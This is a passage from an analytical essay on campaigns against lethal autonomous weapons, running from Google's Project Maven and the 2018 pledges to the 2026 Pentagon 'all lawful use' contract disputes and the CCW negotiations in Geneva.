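The employees deserve most of the credit for the decision on Maven. Greene blamed the backlash, and Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) wrote in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that the company was hoping to head off a rebellion. In *Rise of the tech workers*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots applauds the employees for contributing directly to Google's commitment on weapons.

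A separate effect of the academics' letter is harder to find. It came 18 days before Greene's announcement and surely added to the bad publicity, but by then the petition was months old and people were already resigning. Google also did not endorse a treaty, the main item the academics had added to the employees' list.

The Campaign had not asked for what Google did on 1 June, and Google did not give it the treaty support it had requested. The Campaign has a better claim to credit for the AI Principles, since it had asked for a public policy. But Google had told Gizmodo, before Wareham wrote, that it was drafting "policies and safeguards", so her letter cannot have started that work. The thanks she received may have been sincere or merely polite. By the Campaign's own account, Google's workers became its allies mostly after the workers' April letter, which suggests that the Campaign gave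 an existing protest a wider audience.

Wareham wrote that year to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who had called autonomous weapons "genuinely scary" and proposed a treaty. She asked that Amazon endorse a ban and promise not to help develop the weapons, but she got no reply. Amazon's employees were also protesting that summer, but about facial recognition. The comparison with Google proves little on its own, though it fits the view that Google gave way to its staff.

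### Would the principles have barred Maven?

Google promised in the AI Principles not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for any technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury. The promise goes further than the Campaign wanted in one respect, because it covers a gun that a person aims and fires. But it does not mention autonomy, target recognition or human control.

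Google's 2018 weapons pledge would probably have allowed Maven, because the software's principal purpose was to sort video. "Implementation" seems to refer to how a customer uses the technology, and on that point Maven is a closer case, since the footage could lead to a strike. But Google could reply that the software does not "directly" facilitate injury, because an analyst, a commander and a pilot are all involved between the labeling of the video and a strike. A version installed on an armed drone to pick its targets would be much harder to defend.

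Two other passages might have covered the Maven work. Google ruled out surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", and the tool for watching a whole city comes closer to that than labelling trucks does. Google also promised to consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom product, and the Maven work was custom. But this was only one factor to consider, and Google itself decided how much weight to give it.

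Rasha Abdul Rahim of Amnesty International, a member of the Campaign, argued that if Maven broke Google's new principles, the company had no excuse for finishing the contract, and if Maven did not, the principles had fundamental loopholes. In *Why Project Maven is the litmus test for Google’s new principles*, she also asked who would decide which principles of human rights were "widely accepted", the phrase Google had used.

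Google let the contract run out without saying which it was. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told staff that another company was taking over and would run some of the Maven work on ordinary Google Cloud servers. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. So the reviewers saw no conflict in renting servers to Maven, but we don't know from this how they would have judged the original work. The principles did have some effect. In October 2018 Google decided not to bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, reportedly in part because it might conflict with them.

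The other common criticism was about enforcement. Kelleher (2018) called the pledge vague in the headline of *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, and Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, doubted that the principles could hold the company to account. Google had written the principles, and it alone interpreted them and could change them. The *Fortune* reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, recounts that Google dropped the promise about weapons in February 2025 and agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose".

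Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security took the opposing view in *Nature* in June 2018, arguing that conscientious AI engineers should take part in selected national security projects instead of shunning them all. Google's departure partly supports him, because Maven continued with another supplier and lost only the engineers who were most worried about it. His argument is strongest where the public can see what a democratic army does with the software, but the US drone programme was notoriously secret. It is also an argument against the employees, not the Campaign, which had never asked companies to refuse all military work.

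### The boycott of KAIST

While Google's employees were collecting signatures, Toby Walsh organised a boycott of KAIST, South Korea's leading research university. In February 2018 KAIST had opened a defence AI centre with Hanwha Systems, an arms company, and the Korean press reported that the two were joining a global race to develop autonomous arms. In *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, Walsh and colleagues (2018) said they would not visit the university, host its researchers or work with them until Shin gave an assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". More than 50 researchers from 30 countries signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

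The boycott became public on 4 April and was over by 9 April. Conn (2018) records in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* that Shin said KAIST had no intention of developing such weapons, and promised that it would do no research on weapons without meaningful human control. The 56 signatories accepted this.

The KAIST boycott succeeded faster than any of the researchers' other actions, but they had asked for very little. KAIST may never have planned to do what it promised not to do, and nobody arranged to check that it kept the promise. Park (2018) reported in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* that the university would keep working with Hanwha. The centre's four main projects included navigation for an unmanned submarine and an object-tracking technique similar to Google's work for Maven. Walsh did not object to military AI as such. He told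 Times Higher Education (2018) in *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* that clearing a minefield was a perfect job for a robot.

Walsh and Bengio also signed ICRAC's letter in May, which asked Google to give up military technology altogether. They therefore held Google to a stricter standard than KAIST. They may have done so because Google stores the private data of people all over the world and, according to the letter, such a company should not ally itself with one country's armed forces.

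### The pledge of July 2018

On 18 July 2018, at an AI conference in Stockholm, Max Tegmark announced the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, which any person or organisation could sign. The pledge combines the moral and practical cases for a ban that HRW and the 2015 letter had made separately. The moral case is that there may be nobody culpable for a killing that a machine decides on. The practical case is that the weapons could start an arms race and become instruments of oppression. The pledge omits the word "offensive", which had limited the 2015 request.

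The signatories note that strong international rules are still lacking. Until such rules exist, they promise to "neither participate in nor support" the making, trading or use of lethal autonomous weapons. ICRAC had asked Google for a promise in almost the same words two months earlier.

More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge by the day of its announcement, according to *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018). *FLI July, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) reported more than 220 organisations and 2,800 individuals by 4 August. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman also signed personally. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* names Elon Musk and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research.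 Google itself did not sign, and its subsidiary DeepMind's pledge does not bind it.

Unlike the 2015 letter, which committed people only to calling for a ban, the pledge restricts what signatories may do. FLI's announcement, like Russell's definition, does not count human-controlled drones or systems that only shoot at other weapons as autonomous weapons. The pledge would also have allowed work on Maven. Defense One's *Google DeepMind Researchers Join Pledge Not to Work in Lethal AI* points out that DeepMind could still work for the military, even on classifying images.

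The pledge does not define "support", so some cases are hard to judge. A signatory who writes software that finds vehicles for a drone keeps the promise if an operator approves every shot. If the air force later removes the approval step, the same code becomes part of an autonomous weapon, and the pledge does not settle whether the signatory has broken the promise or must now try to withdraw the software. It also provides no inspections, penalties or way to complain about a signatory, so anyone who breaks the promise risks only embarrassment if someone finds out.

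### How far the signatories spoke for the field

People who sign open letters select themselves, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of what the profession thinks. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to measuring its views. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 researchers with papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Of those asked, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Asked what they would do if their own organisation decided to build such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

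With a response rate that low, people with strong feelings about the ethics of AI may be overrepresented. Each respondent also saw only two of three military applications, so at most about 350 people answered the question on autonomous weapons. But the gap between 58% and 6% is too wide to be explained by a general dislike of armies, because the same kind of people answered both questions. The figure for resignations is less trustworthy, since people risk nothing by threatening to resign in a survey. At Google, some 4,000 people signed the letter against Maven and about a dozen left, although Maven was a milder case than the one in the question.

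Engineers in industry were more open to working with the Pentagon. In *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed 160 AI professionals at US companies for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense*, 38% felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, nearly 40% were neutral, and under a quarter felt negative. CSET later compared this survey with another and concluded that most tech professionals in both were willing to do such work, depending on what it was for.

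These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, because the CSET survey did not ask directly about autonomous weapons and its battlefield example was an augmented-reality headset for soldiers. The surveys suggest that around 2020 most AI researchers held views close to the pledge's narrow promise, and that only a minority shared the demand of Google's employees for no warfare technology at all. The surveys predate the sale of large language models to armed forces, and opinions may have changed since.

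In August 2019 PAX, a Dutch peace organisation in the Campaign, published *Don't be evil?*, which assessed 50 technology companies on whether they made technology relevant to autonomous weapons, whether they worked on related military projects and whether they had promised not to contribute to such weapons. It rated 21 companies "high concern", including Amazon and Microsoft, 22 "medium concern" and seven "best practice". Google was among the seven, largely because of its AI Principles. Five months earlier, Walker had told staff that Maven would go on using Google's servers.

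## What became of the pledges and the treaty, 2019–2026

By the end of 2021 Human Rights Watch had stopped coordinating the Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, and the coalition's own staff ran it. The change seems to have been organisational, since HRW remained a member and the two organisations were still making nearly identical demands in 2026.

In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, China's Unitree and Clearpath, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. The promise also covered guns fired by remote control, which the 2018 pledge allows. But the companies said they did not object to technology that governments already used for defence and policing, and they promised to review customers' plans only "when possible". Buyers can also mount a rifle on a robot dog after delivery without the maker's help.

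Support for a treaty grew faster than the talks advanced. In May 2023 Human Rights Watch (2023) counted at least ninety states in favour and urged them to choose a forum that could produce a treaty in good time, implying that it need not be the CCW. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York. When these opened in May 2025, the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross repeated their call for a binding treaty by 2026 (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

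### Google withdraws its promise

On 4 February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced new AI Principles that no longer listed any uses the company would refuse. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They also wrote that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other things.

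Hassabis later told an interviewer that the world had become much more dangerous, but that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm. He was partly right, because the 2018 principles contained that test. But they also listed things Google would not do regardless of the benefits, and the revision deleted that list. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026, writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis's claim cannot be reconciled with the revision he announced. Turner also recalls that, according to Hassabis, the agreement under which Google bought DeepMind in 2014 ruled out any military or intelligence use of its technology.

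Anna Bacciarelli, who works on AI at HRW, responded that Google's decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

### The Pentagon demands "all lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and Elon Musk's company xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept sued to obtain. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", for purposes ranging from logistics to warfighting. Anthropic was already a willing military supplier when its dispute with the government began.

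On 9 January 2026 a Pentagon memo gave AI contractors 180 days to accept terms allowing any lawful use of their models. Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop both exclusions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation that keeps a supplier out of Pentagon contracts and is meant for cases where an enemy might sabotage military systems.

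Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. In the Pentagon's view, the dispute was over who decides what the armed forces may do. It held that Congress, the courts and elected leaders already set those limits, and that a private company should not be able to veto an operation they allow. This argument is serious because commanders cannot plan around a supplier that might object in the middle of a war, and voters cannot remove Amodei. But it supports buying from another company, not treating one that turned down a contract clause as a possible saboteur.

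Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Microsoft filed a brief in support. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the government's measures and called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute while it considered that case. Lin's ruling was about punishing a company for its public stance, so the Pentagon could still insist on "all lawful use" terms and take its business elsewhere.

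The Pentagon did so within hours of the deadline. OpenAI announced a contract for classified work on 27 February and said it protected the limits Anthropic had wanted. The clause it published allows all lawful purposes, but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI added that its models would run only in the cloud, not on a weapon. This restriction would hamper a drone that has lost its radio link, but not software that picks targets in a data centre and sends out the coordinates.

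### What the law leaves open

OpenAI's clause is only as strict as the rules it refers to. The main one is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012, in the same week as HRW's *Losing Humanity*, and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy defense secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

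Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy every armoured vehicle in a ten-kilometre square within the next hour, and the drones find and attack the vehicles without further human approval. US policy permits this if the weapon has passed its review and the commander has good reason to think the attack complies with the laws of war, and no treaty specifically forbids it. HRW would also consider the area, duration and type of target, but it wants binding limits on all three, and it would forbid the attack outright if the drones were looking for people. Parnell's assurance therefore described what the Pentagon intended in February 2026, and "all lawful use" terms allow the Pentagon to change that intention.

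Google followed in April. In February it had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources. According to press reports, its contract lets the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google cannot veto lawful operations, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. These limits are weaker than OpenAI's, which do include a prohibition, though Pentagon policy already contains the same one. Google said the contract was a responsible way to support national security and that its terms were standard in the industry.

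### Anthropic's objection and HRW's

Amodei objected to using fully autonomous weapons at present, though he did not argue that machines should never decide whom to kill. He wrote that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve it. He also said the weapons needed safeguards that did not yet exist. His objection would therefore lapse once the models and the supervision were good enough.

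HRW also doubted that the weapons would be reliable, but its objection based on dignity would still apply if they became so. Its ban would cover research intended for such weapons, including the kind that Amodei offered to do. Russell's earlier warning about arguments based on poor accuracy applies especially to Anthropic, because the company's own engineers are working to fix the unreliability on which its refusal is based.

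Few of the earlier promises had hurt their signatories, but the refusal did hurt Anthropic. It had little effect on the weapons, though, because a supplier's terms bind only the users of its own product. By May the Pentagon had "all lawful use" agreements with eight other companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI.

### Petitions, a court brief and a resignation

About 250 Google researchers signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to stop any deal without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In April more than 600 employees asked Sundar Pichai to refuse classified AI work altogether. By then Dean, who had signed the 2018 pledge, had joined other Google and OpenAI employees in a court brief supporting Anthropic. *The New York Times* reported in March that the brief and the memory of Maven had made some Pentagon officials wary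 of relying on Google. This wariness, the clearest effect of the protests on record, ended before May.

The letter against Maven had nearly 4,000 signatures, and the smaller number of signatures in 2026 may partly explain the different result. Google had also just seen what the government did to a company that refused, although there is no public evidence that this determined its decision.

Turner has given the most detailed account from inside the company, though readers cannot check what he writes about private conversations. He drafted 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules that would have required human control of each attack and a neutral auditor to check compliance. The proposal would have left missile defence and logistics open to the Pentagon. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. Turner writes that their juniors looked at it, but the senior staff never got back to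 him. He also had lunch with Dean, hoping that Dean would threaten to resign. He guesses that Dean did not, because the contract would otherwise have contained at least some binding limits. This is a weak inference, because the Pentagon was refusing such limits on principle and might have refused them even if Dean had made the threat. Turner left on 9 June.

Turner is also disappointed in Stuart Russell, whose lab he once worked in. Russell leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held a conference in Paris in late February. By Turner's account, Russell agreed on stage to seek a statement from the association supporting AI companies that face government coercion, and promised to poll its members. Neither the statement nor the poll appeared. Russell had said he would hold the poll only if there was time before the deadline. He called the Pentagon's threats an "extortion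 racket" in front of the audience, but when Turner asked what Google and OpenAI should do, Russell said it seemed to be up to them.

The complaint about the poll is fair. Anthropic's lawsuit went on for weeks after the deadline and Google did not sign for two months, so lack of time explains only the first few days. It is much less clear that a statement would have influenced Google. Russell's silence about one contract also does not show that he had changed his mind about the weapons. Turner makes a similar complaint about Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed a call for international "red lines" on AI a few months earlier. His essay includes no reply from Russell, Dean or Hassabis.

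Few people resigned. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, gave notice over the deal in the summer. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind in October. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids. She stopped working the day after the April deal became public and used up her sick leave and holiday. She also objected to Google's contract with Israel, and she did not want to help kill people with any kind of weapon, a position closer to that of the Google employees of 2018 than to the Campaign's.

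### Does supplying a general model break the pledge?

Signatories of the 2018 pledge promised to "neither participate in nor support" making or using lethal autonomous weapons. In a hypothetical case, a signatory helps build Google's Gemini model. Google supplies it for any lawful purpose, and the Pentagon puts it into software that chooses targets for drones, which then attack without anyone's approval.

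On a strict reading, the signatory has broken the promise, perhaps since the day Google signed the contract. "Support" must cover something that "participate" does not, most obviously help from people who do not build the weapon themselves. The Pentagon had just punished a supplier for excluding autonomous weapons, so Google had good reason to expect that the Pentagon might use a model for one. Turner leans towards this reading and thinks signatories should explain how staying at Google is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold it, or quit.

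On a more lenient reading, "support" means help aimed at an autonomous weapon. Gemini also drafts emails and plans deliveries, and if selling it to the Pentagon counts as support, selling the Pentagon laptops would too. When Goose described HRW's ban to AI researchers in 2015, he also made developers' intentions part of the test. Google states in the contract that its system is not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and there is no public evidence that Gemini is in one. Also, DeepMind signed the pledge, but Google, which made the contract, did not.

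The comparison with laptops is less convincing than it looks, because the laptop maker has promised nothing. Someone who promises not to support a thing should at least try to find out whether they are supporting it. Signatories working under the Google contract cannot find out, because the work is classified, and they could not stop it if they knew. It is therefore uncertain whether an ordinary engineer's promise still holds. A signatory with power over the terms has less excuse, and that applies at least as much to Elon Musk, whose SpaceX accepted "all lawful use", as to anyone at Google. Under Anthropic's terms, a signatory could have supplied the same kind of model and kept the pledge on either reading.

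### What states agreed in Geneva

A treaty would make the wording of private pledges matter less. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the CCW's members to use their November Review Conference to adopt a mandate to negotiate one. In 2012 HRW had wanted a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. It now wanted to ban systems that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and to regulate the rest.

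By September 2026, the CCW's expert group had spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement Bonnie Docherty delivered to the group on 1 September, urged states to keep the draft's passage on human control and judgement. Under that passage, a responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon, only a human could change its targets, and people could switch it off. HRW still wanted a ban on systems that target people, which the draft lacked, but said this could wait for the negotiations.

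The group then adopted a weaker text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless called it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

At the Review Conference, about 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). All 128 parties had to agree. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold describes how the text shrank. He works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, and is openly disappointed.

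Early in the week, most states backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, the proposed protocol had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m., the draft no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions", and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

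News organisations described this result in opposite ways. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) and The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) presented it as a beginning, and the latter reported that states would start drafting. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, said the effort to set rules had stalled.

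Both descriptions are defensible. The new mandate is a step forward because it is to produce the instrument itself, while the old one was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The verb "elaborate" matters less than the campaigners' anger about it suggests, since the UN committee that wrote the 2024 convention on cybercrime had the same verb in its mandate. But that committee knew it was writing a convention. States in Geneva left open whether their instrument will be legally binding, and any one of them can prevent that. The conference failed to agree on the mandate that HRW had asked for.

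HRW called the outcome "disappointing". The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) argued for moving the issue to another forum. In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) had already described one way around the veto. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties can call a negotiating conference open to all states. A majority is 65, and by the coalition's count 66 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, though some might not do so without Russia and the United States.
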